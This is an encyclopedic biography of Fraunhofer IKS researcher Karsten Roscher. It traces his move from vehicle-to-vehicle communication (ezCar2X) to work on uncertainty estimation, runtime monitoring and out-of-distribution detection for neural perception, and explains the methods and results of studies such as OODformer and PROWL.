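# Karsten Roscher and dependable machine perception at Fraunhofer IKS

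## Career: from vehicle communication to machine perception

Karsten Roscher is a German computer scientist and electrical engineer who heads the department "Industrial Sensing Systems" at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich. The institute, part of Germany's large applied research organisation Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, studies how to make software that contains artificial intelligence safe enough for cars and factories. Roscher works on perception, the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings. Neural networks do much of this processing for camera images, and they can be wrong without any outward sign. Much of the research he has co-authored since 2020 concerns how to detect, while a system is running, that a network's output is unreliable. He previously worked on radio communication between vehicles.

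### Vehicle communication at Fraunhofer ESK

Roscher studied computer science and electrical engineering at Ilmenau University of Technology. He holds the titles Dipl.-Inf. and Dipl.-Ing., which come from the Diplom, the degree German universities generally awarded before they moved to bachelor's and master's programmes. His Fraunhofer IKS staff profile, *Karsten Roscher*, gives no dates for his studies. Neither the profile nor his entry in the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's publication database, *Roscher, Karsten*, lists a doctorate.

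After graduating, he joined the Fraunhofer Institute for Embedded Systems and Communication Technology ESK, also in Munich, where he worked on reliable real-time communication in networks whose members keep changing, as they do when cars drive in and out of each other's radio range. His methods already included machine learning. The earliest paper listed under his name in the computer-science bibliography dblp dates from 2012 and describes a module for simulating how messages travel through such a network.

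The best-documented product of these years is ezCar2X, a software framework for radio communication between vehicles and between vehicles and roadside equipment (V2X). Developers who want to try out a new warning function for cars first need radio protocols, a precise position, a digital map and access to the car's internal data network, all of which ezCar2X supplies ready-made. Roscher's colleague Josef Jiru described it in 2013 as a collection of C++ libraries for Linux and Windows, with components for the European V2X standards, for sensors such as GPS, and for displays such as tablets. Developers can combine the parts or replace one without changing the rest, and unused functions use no computing power.

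Jiru also describes the kind of system that ESK wanted to build this way. In the example, a car crashes on a three-lane motorway and transmits a warning to a roadside station and to the vehicles behind it, which pass it on. Lights in the reflector posts start to blink, beginning at the accident site, to warn drivers without a radio unit too.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Publications* lists Roscher as first author of the two main papers on the framework. The 2013 paper, written with Jiru and two others, presents ezCar2X as a modular framework for rapid prototyping. The 2014 paper, which has four co-authors, deals with running prototypes both on real devices and in simulations. In June of that year he and Sebastian Bittl, also of ESK, gave a presentation on the same theme in Seville, *Towards efficient methodologies for rapid-prototyping of communication technologies and cooperative ITS applications*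 (2014). First authorship of the papers suggests a leading part, but the author lists do not show who built which component. Over the next few years he published on forwarding urgent messages from car to car with little delay and on distributing the digital certificates that secure them.

### From ESK to IKS

ESK became IKS around 2019. At the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's seventieth anniversary celebrations, the society and Munich's two large universities signed a statement of intent to establish the new institute. Its executive director, Mario Trapp, explained in the institute's *Safe Intelligence Magazine 2019 / 2020* that IKS would build on ESK's experience with dependable, highly connected systems and add artificial intelligence. The subject of Roscher's publications changed around the same time. The dblp list has papers on vehicle networks for every year from 2015 to 2018, no papers for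 2019, and four papers for 2020, three of them about neural networks.

Roscher heads a department at Fraunhofer IKS, though its name differs between sources. The earliest dated source to name him as a department head, Fraunhofer IKS's trade-fair announcement *Simplicity meets efficiency* (2025), calls the department "Industrial Sensors". The institute's undated list of contributors, Fraunhofer IKS's *Authors*, gives his title as head of "Industrial Sensing Systems". Neither source states when he took the post or what position he held before. An undated leaflet, Fraunhofer IKS's *Modular Concept Learning*, lists his frequent co-author Lena Heidemann under "Dependable Perception & Imaging". That may be an earlier name for the same department, though the leaflet does not mention Roscher.

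The department serves factories, although many of Roscher's papers use examples from road traffic. Fraunhofer IKS's *Industrial Sensors* describes two main lines of work. One is detecting people near robots, so that companies need fewer fences and light barriers between them. The other is visual quality inspection, which is usually hampered by a shortage of pictures of defective parts. The department offers an inspection system that decides clear cases itself and passes critical ones to human experts, whose answers help it take over more of the work.

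The 2025 announcement reports a 0% error rate for this inspection system in tests on "various applications". That figure is hard to interpret without the share of cases that went to the experts, because a system that passes every difficult case to them can avoid errors and still save little labour.

### Why neural perception is hard to make safe

In conventional safety engineering, engineers specify what the software must do and test the program against that specification. Both steps are difficult for a neural network. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper that Roscher co-authored, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe the paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, for example of what defines a human. In practice, the training data have to replace the missing definition. Testing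 the program code is not enough either, because a network's behaviour comes from parameters that it acquired in training, as Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Environment Perception* points out. Engineers therefore have to test the network on examples, but no set of examples covers every combination of weather, road and driving situation, and success in one scene does not guarantee success in a slightly different one.

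A network's confidence in a prediction is also a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. Many image-recognition models attach a confidence value between 0 and 1 to each prediction. The Fraunhofer IKS magazine warns against reading 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, since powerful networks tend to report high confidence for false predictions as well. It gives the example of a model trained only on images of dogs and cats. Shown a jaguar, the model classifies it as a pet cat with very high confidence, because a jaguar looks more like a cat than a dog. The jaguar is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that differs markedly from the model's training data, whereas another photograph of a pet cat would be in-distribution. On the road, the same weakness could cause a car to miss a person in disguise or in an unusual pose.

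Researchers therefore try to obtain a better signal than the raw confidence value. An uncertainty estimate is a number reported with a prediction that indicates how far the prediction should be trusted. It improves safety only if another part of the system acts on it. A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs or outputs while the system is operating. If it flags a prediction as doubtful, the system switches to a fallback, a behaviour that is safe even if the prediction is wrong. For example, a robot arm can stop, or an inspection line can send the part to a person.

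Fallbacks can make a system less available, however. Trapp remarked in the magazine that a car parked in a garage tends to be safe but is not available to anyone, and a robot that stops at every shadow has much the same defect. The institute's safety concept therefore combines monitoring from outside the network with information from inside it. According to the magazine, outside monitoring alone would either let too many errors through or raise too many false alarms. Any monitor has to be judged both by how many dangerous errors it catches and by how much useful work the system can still do.

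According to his Fraunhofer IKS profile, Roscher combines runtime monitoring with learning methods that give reliable models even from small amounts of data, in order to "teach the AI models to doubt". In a working system, this doubt typically takes the form of a score and a threshold, and the research problem is to find a score that rises when the network is wrong and stays low when it is right.

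### Collaborators and funding

Roscher has done nearly all of this work in teams, and dblp lists no paper by him alone. Adrian Schwaiger, who co-authored two 2020 studies on uncertainty estimates, was a researcher at IKS. Computer&Automation's *A tour of the AI 2020 forum* quotes him on getting more information from neural networks about their decisions. His entry in the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's database, *Schwaiger, Adrian*, now lists him as a former member of the institute. Franziska Schwaiger, a different person, was first author of a 2021 study of confidence values and a 2023 study of errors in person detection. dblp gives no affiliation for her.

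Poulami Sinhamahapatra works in Roscher's department, and Fraunhofer IKS's leaflet *Dependable Person Detection* names her as a contact there. She was already a research fellow at the institute in January 2021, when it published a portrait of her, *It´s fun when ideas work out*. Her papers with Roscher include the main ones on recognising unknown objects: OODformer, a study of clustering, and the later method PROWL. Tom Haider, also of IKS, led three papers with Roscher on software agents that learn by trial and error and then encounter new conditions. Gereon Weiß, spelled Weiss on English-language papers, co-authored one of them. He heads a neighbouring department, "Automation Systems", and wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Augsburg on self-adapting embedded systems, according to his Fraunhofer IKS profile.

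Roscher's most frequent co-author from outside the institute is Stephan Günnemann of the Technical University of Munich. The dblp list shows ten separate works they wrote together, on topics from object detection (2020) to grading spinal fractures (2024).

Much of the money came from the state of Bavaria. Its economics ministry paid for the roadside warning project that Jiru described in 2013 and later financed the expansion of IKS itself through the "IKS-Ausbauprojekt" (IKS expansion project). The expansion project included a subproject on dependable environment perception. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncovering difficult situations for autonomous driving systems* describes this subproject as a search for situations that will be difficult for a driving system, carried out during its design. The expansion project also supported two of Roscher's 2024 papers, discussed below, and the 2026 white paper,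 according to the publication record for Kurzidem and colleagues.

### The publication record

dblp's list of Roscher's publications, last updated in July 2024, contains 34 conference and workshop papers and nine preprints. Seven of the preprints are versions of papers also on the list, so there are 36 separate works. Fourteen deal with vehicle networks. The other 22 concern machine learning and its safety, with topics ranging from medical images to robot navigation and the effects of compressing a network to save computing power. Ten of these 22 appeared at SafeAI and AISafety, two series of AI safety workshops that run alongside large AI conferences. Workshop papers are often short and report early results, so they may not be conclusive. The CSAuthors page *Karsten Roscher* lists at least 39 papers, including two from a 2024 computer-vision conference that dblp did not yet have. Neither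 list includes the ezCar2X papers of 2013 and 2014.

Two of the 2024 papers move away from monitoring. In *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign*, Geissler, Roscher and Trapp (2024) use a large language model to help engineers with safety analysis, which traces how a fault in one part of a system could lead to harm. They note that language models working with structured data often drift from the required rules when reasoning step by step, and choose software tools less accurately as the number of tools grows. Their agent splits the reasoning into very small decisions, each of which narrows what may come next. They present it as a basis for an interactive tool and leave larger sets of concepts and longer chains of decisions to future work.

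The other paper, *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024), changes the design of the perception model itself. It replaces one large image classifier with many small networks, each trained separately to recognise a single visual concept, such as a round shape, a red border or the number 5. A further step combines their outputs to identify the traffic sign. If one concept causes errors, engineers can repair that module without changing the others.

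The team showed that some errors can be anticipated before any training. They described the signs in a standard German collection by 43 concepts and counted how many concepts differ between each pair of signs. The Yield sign differed from most other triangular signs in only one concept, the symbol in the middle, which Yield lacks. If the network for that symbol failed, the system would mistake a warning sign for a Yield sign, which could be dangerous in traffic. Because the Yield triangle points downwards and the others point upwards, the team replaced the concept "triangular" with two concepts, one for each direction. Warning signs and the Yield sign now differ in three concepts instead of one, so the failure of a single network no longer makes the system confuse them. "Pedestrians" and "Children crossing" still differ in only one concept. Heidemann and colleagues consider that confusion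 unlikely to matter for safety, but they leave the final judgement to the designers of the system that acts on the result.

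## Can a network tell when it may be wrong? Two studies from 2020

A car whose camera software mistakes a pedestrian for a post may still avoid a collision if the prediction has low confidence, which can trigger a fallback. High confidence in the same mistake would not trigger one. Henne, Schwaiger and two colleagues, including Roscher, used a similar example in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020) to argue that accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety, since it counts both mistakes equally. The paper compares five existing ways of obtaining a confidence value. A second 2020 study co-authored by Roscher tested whether such values also reveal out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

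### Five ways to obtain a confidence value

The networks in the first study classify images by assigning each one a single label from a fixed list. The last step is usually the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each class's raw score and divides by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The simplest measure of the network's confidence is the largest of these numbers. Henne and colleagues used it as their baseline, although it is known to be overconfident.

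Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, passes the same image through the network many times and averages the softmax outputs. If the prediction changes from pass to pass, the averaged confidence is lower.

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks with the same design. Each starts from different random weights and trains on all the data, and the method averages their softmax outputs. The different starting weights lead the networks to different solutions, so they may disagree on a difficult image even if they agree on easy ones.

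Learned confidence gives a single network a second output, a number c between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the predicted class is to be right. The training images have labels for their class but none for confidence, so the training procedure needs another way to produce useful values of c. It offers hints. Before it scores a prediction, it mixes in part of the correct answer:

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

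Here p is the softmax value for a class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Suppose the correct class has p = 0.6 and the network outputs c = 0.5. The adjusted value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the value for the correct class, so the hint lowers the penalty from 0.51 to 0.22.

If hints carried no penalty, the network could reach a perfect score by always setting c to 0. The procedure therefore adds a second penalty, −λ log c, which is zero at c = 1 and grows without limit as c approaches 0. The engineers choose the weight λ, which determines how heavily hints are penalized. At c = 0.5 the second penalty is 0.69λ. If λ is 0.1, the total penalty in the example is 0.29, well below the 0.51 without a hint. If λ is 1, the total is 0.92, which is higher than without a hint. The total is the same with or without the hint when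 λ is about 0.42.

The balance depends on how good the prediction is. A hint of the same size is worthwhile up to a λ of about 2.5 when p is only 0.1, but only up to 0.007 when p is 0.99. Training therefore pushes c down on images that the network tends to get wrong and up on the others. Once in use, the network gets no hints, and c serves as the confidence value.

Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax step. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. The method adds 1 to each amount, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets 0.1. If one class has 90 units of evidence and the others have none, the sum is 100 and that class gets 0.91. Because the total evidence can vary, unlike softmax values, which always add up to 1, the output can separate an image with strong evidence for two classes from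 an image with little evidence for any. The amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Like learned confidence, the method needs only one pass per image, which matters for a computer in a car.

### Remaining errors and remaining accuracy

Researchers often judge confidence values by their calibration, which is how closely they match actual accuracy. Predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. However, well-calibrated confidence values can still be useless for monitoring. A network that is right on 90% of images and assigns 90% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values can't be used to separate the right predictions from the wrong ones.

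Henne and colleagues therefore measured what happens when a system acts on the confidence value. The system uses predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and switches to its fallback for the rest. The remaining error rate (RER) is the share of all inputs for which the model is confident but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share for which it is confident and right. Rejecting every prediction would bring both rates to zero. The acceptable balance between them depends on the application, so the team plotted both rates for 200 thresholds.

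They used three public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes such as automobile, truck and dog, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark covers 43 kinds of sign. The team tried the methods on a simple six-layer network and on VGG16, a much larger standard design.

CIFAR-10 shows the trade-off most clearly. The RER could fall from almost 12% to 2% if a RAR of 75% was acceptable. For 1,000 images, this works out roughly as follows:

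| Outcome | Every prediction accepted | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 880 | 750 |
| Confident and wrong | 120 | 20 |
| Sent to the fallback | 0 | 230 |

The 230 images in the fallback include about 100 errors and 130 correct predictions, so the system gives up 1.3 correct answers for each error it avoids. Among the 770 predictions that the system still uses, about 97% are right, compared with 88% before. These numbers would probably be acceptable on an inspection line with people standing by. For a car with no other safeguard, 20 confident errors in 1,000 images would be far too many.

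### What worked and what failed

Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. Five networks gave good results, seven were slightly better, and more than seven did not help further. Monte Carlo dropout needed 10 to 20 passes for good results and still improved slightly with 100. An ensemble of seven therefore takes less computation than dropout with 100 passes, but it requires keeping seven networks in memory.

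The differences on MNIST are too small to conclude much from. The RER fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with only a slight loss of RAR, but the team warned that such differences often involve only a handful of images.

Learned confidence came a strong second on CIFAR-10, but part of its success may be due to the network it ran on. The method worked considerably better with VGG16, and the team used that larger network for it while mostly reporting the other methods on the six-layer one. The team called for more research on how the methods depend on network design.

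On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles were the best calibrated, and softmax was often overconfident. Learned confidence and evidential learning gave low confidence values to many correct predictions. This is safer than overconfidence, but it sends more cases to the fallback. But these two methods also spread their values over the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives engineers finer control over the threshold.

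Plain softmax did better than the team expected, especially on traffic signs. They attributed this to the small size of the six-layer network, since earlier research had found small networks to be well calibrated. The VGG16 result supports this explanation, because that network's softmax values on CIFAR-10 were much worse calibrated and less useful for reducing the RER. The good softmax result is therefore of limited use for work with large networks.

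Two methods failed in some of the tests. Evidential learning did not perform reasonably on traffic signs with either network, so the team left those results out. In a later white paper from the institute, *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues blamed unstable training and reported that the second study had solved the problem. Monte Carlo dropout failed with VGG16 on all three datasets. The outputs hardly varied between passes, even after the team added more dropout layers, so the repeated passes added almost no information. The team suspected that the large network had learned many redundant routes to the same answer, and that switching some off made no difference.

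The team presented the study at the SafeAI 2020 workshop, where it shared the best paper award with a paper by Rick Salay and colleagues on safety rules for uncertain perception. The programme committee nominated five papers, and the workshop's participants voted.

### Images of an unknown kind

The first study tested the networks only on classes they had learned. When an object belongs to none of those classes, every label the network can assign is wrong. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2020), Adrian Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra, Jens Gansloser and Roscher asked whether the same kind of confidence values would be low enough in such cases to trigger the fallback.

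According to the white paper, the team trained three types of network, VGG16, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet, on three datasets and paired each dataset with a source of unknown images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes. For networks trained on German traffic signs, they were pictures of Belgian signs. The third dataset, NWPU-RESISC45, consists of aerial views, and the team used a different part of it for the unknown images. In all three pairs, the unknown images are of the same general type as the known ones, which makes the test harder and more realistic than requiring a network trained on handwritten digits to reject photographs.

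RER and RAR also apply here, but any confident prediction on an unknown image counts as an error. In an invented example where 200 of 1,000 test images are unknown, a perfect monitor sends all 200 to the fallback, and they add nothing to the RER. If the monitor accepts all of them, they add 20 percentage points. The team compared each method's results on known images alone with those on a mixture of known and unknown images, and with the worst case, in which no unknown image is rejected.

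Deep ensembles again performed best. Evidential learning, which needs only one network, was close behind, even though it had failed on traffic signs in the first study. But the answer to the question in the title was no. The methods could detect some of the unknown images with a reasonable loss of accuracy. According to the white paper by Henne and colleagues, however, a significant portion remained that no method could reject without greatly reducing the system's overall performance.

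The jaguar classified as a pet cat helps explain why. All members of an ensemble learn from the same pictures, and all learn features that separate cats from dogs. A jaguar has many of the cat features, so the members can agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between networks is evidence that an image is easy to sort into the known classes, but the image may still belong to none of them.

### A mathematical reason for false confidence

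Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, for a large family of networks, confidence values cannot reliably identify inputs far from the training data. The proof covers classifiers with a softmax output and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

The ReLUs in such a network divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. Ulmer and Cinà let one feature of the input grow without limit. Eventually the input stays in a single region that extends to infinity. If the matrix V for that region has no zero entries, each raw score then rises or falls steadily without limit. Softmax becomes less and less sensitive to these changes, so its output converges to a fixed value.

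For example, suppose there are two classes whose raw scores in the outermost region are 2x and x. The softmax value of the first class is 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. The prediction becomes more certain as the input moves further from the training data, whereas a reliable detector would output increasing uncertainty.

The proof extends to ensembles and to methods such as Monte Carlo dropout. If every member's output settles at a fixed value, so do the average and other common measures of uncertainty, including the variance between members.

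However, the theorem does not fully explain the results of Schwaiger and colleagues. It describes what happens as a feature grows without limit, but pixel brightness has a fixed maximum, so a photograph of an unfamiliar sign is not extreme in this sense. Medical measurements, which motivated Ulmer and Cinà, fit the assumption better. The proof also covers only uncertainty measures based on softmax outputs, so it does not directly apply to evidential learning or the separate confidence output c. Still, it shows that averaging over more networks of this kind will not by itself produce a warning far from the training data.

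### Later findings on the same methods

The 2020 studies dealt with classifying whole images, but a car must also locate objects within an image. According to the white paper, the institute chose deep ensembles for this task and looked for ways to reduce the computation they require. An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and removes the others. The 2021 study led by Franziska Schwaiger, with Roscher as a co-author, found that this step can make a detector overconfident even if its original outputs are well calibrated. One likely reason is that the highest of several imperfect scores tends to be too high. Engineers therefore need to check calibration both before and after this step.

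Research on ensembles that need less computation and memory has had mixed results. In a batch ensemble, the members share most of their weights and each has only a small set of its own. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) tested this method on industrial images, an application close to the quality inspection that Roscher's department offers. The batch ensemble matched the deep ensemble in accuracy and uncertainty, and used considerably less training time, running time and memory. But *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) describes conflicting findings on image classification. The original 2020 paper on the method found it competitive with deep ensembles, whereas a 2026 analysis by Zamyatin and colleagues found it worse. A company would have to test the method on its own images before relying on the savings.

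Roscher has continued to recommend uncertainty estimates. *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification for Trustworthy AI* (Deuschel, Foltyn et al., 2024), a chapter he co-wrote for the book *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence*, advises developers to use them to increase confidence in AI systems and to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter divides the methods into those that work on the data, those that modify the network's architecture and those that developers apply afterwards. The type of method affects who can use it. Learned confidence, for example, requires a new output and new training, which may not be possible for a company that has bought a finished network.

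More recent tests support the negative answer from 2020. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods, including a neural network ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning, on artificial data with two classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the deep-learning methods consistently gave higher uncertainty on OOD data. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their three datasets, but artificial data have the advantage that the true probabilities are known.

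They also explain why good calibration can conflict with caution where data are scarce. Suppose the only observation belongs to class 1. The statistically unbiased estimate, which equals the observed frequency, gives class 1 a probability of 100%, leaving no uncertainty. An estimate that starts by treating all possible frequencies as equally likely gives it two-thirds. The second estimate is more sensible after one observation, but it is biased and so cannot be perfectly calibrated. Far from the training data, this bias towards doubt is desirable.

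*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic objection. Methods based on uncertainty treat a high value as a sign that the input is OOD, but a network can be uncertain about a known class and confident about an unknown one. A blurred photograph of a dog may be hard to tell from a cat, while the jaguar is easy to classify as a cat even though it belongs to no known class. Any threshold strict enough to reject the jaguar would also reject the blurred dog. The paper finds that larger models, more data and estimates of the network's own lack of knowledge do not remove these errors. It makes a similar objection to methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, the approach that Roscher and his colleagues took up next.

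## Recognising what a model has never seen

The 2020 study by Schwaiger and colleagues showed that confidence values miss many unknown images, so Roscher and his co-authors turned to an earlier stage of the network. Before a classifier scores the known classes, it converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The embedding keeps more of what is in the picture than the class scores, which show only how the known classes compare with one another. Images with similar content usually have similar embeddings. A jaguar's embedding may be closer to those of cats than to those of dogs and still be unusually far from that of every cat in the training data.

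### Distance from the known classes

In *OODformer*, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) built a detector on this idea using a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into small squares, converts each one into a list of numbers, and adds one more list, the class token, which belongs to no square. Every layer updates each list with information from all the others, weighted by their content. By the last layer, the class token summarises the whole image, and the detector uses it as the embedding. Convolutional networks, the older standard design, mainly combine neighbouring parts of an image in each layer. The team expected the transformer to be better at registering which parts of an object occur together.

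The detector derives two scores from the class token. One is the usual softmax confidence. The other is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class, which takes into account how widely that class is spread:

D = (x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ

Here x is the embedding of the new image, μ is the mean embedding of the class's training images, and Σ is their covariance, which describes their spread in each direction. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the mean by 2 in the first number gets D = 4/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second number instead, D = 4/0.25 = 16, because the class hardly varies in that direction. The detector flags an image if D is above one threshold or the confidence is below another.

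The team compared detectors by AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown image gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen known one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. OODformer's distance score set several records in 2021:

| Known images | Unknown images | Best earlier method | OODformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 98.6% |
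| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet30 (30 kinds of object) | Birds | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet30 | Dogs | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The two CIFAR tests are hard because the collections have related classes. For example, a network trained to recognise the trucks in CIFAR-10 should reject the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Pictures of house numbers are much easier to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, and on that test an earlier method still scored slightly higher, at 99.9% against 99.5%.

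The distance score helped most when there were many known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, the transformer's softmax confidence alone reached 97.7%, almost as high as the distance score. With the datasets swapped, softmax confidence reached only 88.9%, compared with 96.1% for the distance score.

Part of the success may come from pretraining, because the team started from transformers already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Pretraining does not explain everything, since a convolutional network with ImageNet pretraining reached only 90.1% on the first test in the table, while a transformer with just 5 million parameters reached 94.4%. But it does make it less clear which objects are unknown to the model. One of the OOD collections in the study is itself a subset of ImageNet, so the transformer may have been trained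 on images of the same objects. The 2021 results therefore do not show how well the method would detect an object that was missing from both rounds of training.

### Clusters of different sizes

The distance to the nearest class is most useful when each class forms a compact group in the embedding space, well apart from the others. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) examined how much this depends on the training method. They compared three methods, mainly on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

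Ordinary cross-entropy training penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability, and affects the embeddings only indirectly. Contrastive training moves the embeddings directly, pulling some pairs of images together and pushing others apart. SimCLR, the self-supervised version, pulls together altered copies of the same photo, for example with different cropping or colours. It uses no class labels, so it also pushes apart photos of two different dogs. SupCon, the supervised version, uses the labels to pull all photos of dogs together.

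The team measured the resulting groups in two ways. Global separation is the distance from a cluster to the nearest other cluster minus the typical distance within the cluster, divided by the larger of the two. If the distances are 0.2 within and 0.8 between, the separation is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If they are 0.5 within and 0.4 between, it is −0.2, and the clusters overlap. Cluster purity, which applies when an algorithm forms the clusters without seeing the labels, is the share of a cluster's images that belong to its most common class. A cluster of 500 images with 490 dogs has a purity of 98%.

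SupCon produced well-separated clusters. When an algorithm regrouped its CIFAR-10 embeddings into ten clusters, their purity was around 90%, so they largely matched the ten classes. SimCLR's classes mostly overlapped. The team was surprised that cross-entropy gave reasonably distinct clusters even though nothing in that method explicitly pulls images together. Cats and dogs formed poor clusters under all three methods.

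The OOD test then works as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of the training images and the mean of each cluster.
2. Record how far the reference images in each cluster are from its mean.
3. Measure how far a new image is from each mean, and find where that distance ranks among the recorded ones.
4. Treat the image as unknown if it is unusually far from every cluster.

Earlier detectors usually applied a single distance threshold to all clusters, which makes sense only if the clusters are about the same size. The team defined a cluster's radius as the distance from its centre that contains 95% of its training images, and found that the largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest. If those radii were 0.25 and 0.10, a global threshold of 0.25 would accept an image 0.20 from the centre of the small cluster, twice that cluster's radius. A global threshold of 0.10 would reject many familiar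 images in the large cluster. A separate threshold for each cluster should avoid both errors.

In practice, global thresholds gave slightly better AUROC scores than cluster-specific ones in most cases, possibly because the clusters overlap so much that their individual sizes matter little. A newer method for object detectors had more success with a similar idea. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares each detected box only with known objects of the same size and the same contact with the image border. Its AUROC scores on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, are 95.1% and 97.5% in two tests, the best among methods that use no external model.

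No training method did best in every test in the 2022 study, which presents its AUROC scores in charts rather than as numbers. SimCLR did best with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, provided that the detector treated all known images as one cluster. When the datasets were swapped, ordinary cross-entropy outperformed both contrastive methods, using one cluster per class and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. On a smaller network, SimCLR outperformed the supervised methods. The team concluded that there was "no clear winner and not even a solid trend, yet". A good score on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on another, and the extra computation that contrastive training requires may bring no benefit.

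Unknown images that resemble the known ones were consistently much harder to detect. In a related study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 150 bird species and scored new images by their distance to stored parts of training images. AUROC was 95.8% for pictures of house numbers, but only 69.1% for 50 other bird species.

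### PROWL: finding unknown objects in a scene

These detectors judge whole images, but a car also needs to locate the unknown object. It has to tell a dog on the road from a hedge behind it, even if neither resembles the training data. The usual solution is to train a network on thoroughly labelled street scenes, often with examples of strange objects added. *Finding Dino* (2024), by Sinhamahapatra, Franziska Schwaiger, Shirsha Bose, Huiyu Wang, Roscher and Günnemann, presented PROWL ("prototype-based OOD detection without labels"), a method that avoids this training. The work was part of safe.trAIn, a project with funding from the European Union and the German economics ministry.

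PROWL relies on DINOv2, a vision model that learned general-purpose embeddings from 142 million unlabelled images. Engineers first list the classes they expect in the system's surroundings, such as road, car and person. For each class they choose a few example objects, and DINOv2 computes embeddings for many small areas of each object. The average of an object's embeddings is a prototype, and the prototypes of all listed classes form a reference bank.

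PROWL compares each location in a new image with every prototype by cosine similarity and keeps the highest value. It rescales these values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then subtracts each from 1. Locations that score above 0.55 count as unknown. For example, if the similarities in an image range from 0.2 to 0.8, a location with 0.4 scores 1 − (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.67 and counts as unknown. If PROWL rescales each image separately, as the formula suggests, the least familiar location always scores 1, so even an image with nothing unusual in it would contain some "unknown" pixels.

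A second step removes much of this noise. A separate model, CutLER, outlines the foreground objects in the image without naming them. PROWL marks an outlined object as unknown if most of its pixels are unknown, and ignores scattered pixels elsewhere.

The name "without labels" is slightly inaccurate, because someone has to outline and name the example objects. But five examples per class already gave good results, and using more than 15 added little. Twenty examples for each of the 19 classes in the road tests would make 380 objects.

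The road tests use two measures. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, what share of the flagged pixels belong to unknown objects. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough for it to find 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects. RoadAnomaly contains fairly large objects, such as animals or a carriage, anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle has mostly small obstacles on the road.

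| Dataset | Measure | PROWL alone | PROWL with CutLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | Average precision | 46.0% | 75.3% |
| RoadAnomaly | False-alarm rate | 26.6% | 1.8% |
| RoadObstacle | Average precision | 11.1% | 73.5% |
| RoadObstacle | False-alarm rate | 47.0% | 5.6% |

Most of the performance thus depends on the object outlines. On RoadAnomaly, the best competitor trained on street scenes but not on strange objects reached a higher average precision, 79.8%, but with far more false alarms, 18.2%. If a method never found 95% of the unknown pixels, the team measured its false alarms at the highest detection rate it reached. This could favour PROWL, which cannot find an object that CutLER fails to outline. The comparison is also less firm because the team used images with published answers instead of the benchmark's test images, whose answers are secret.

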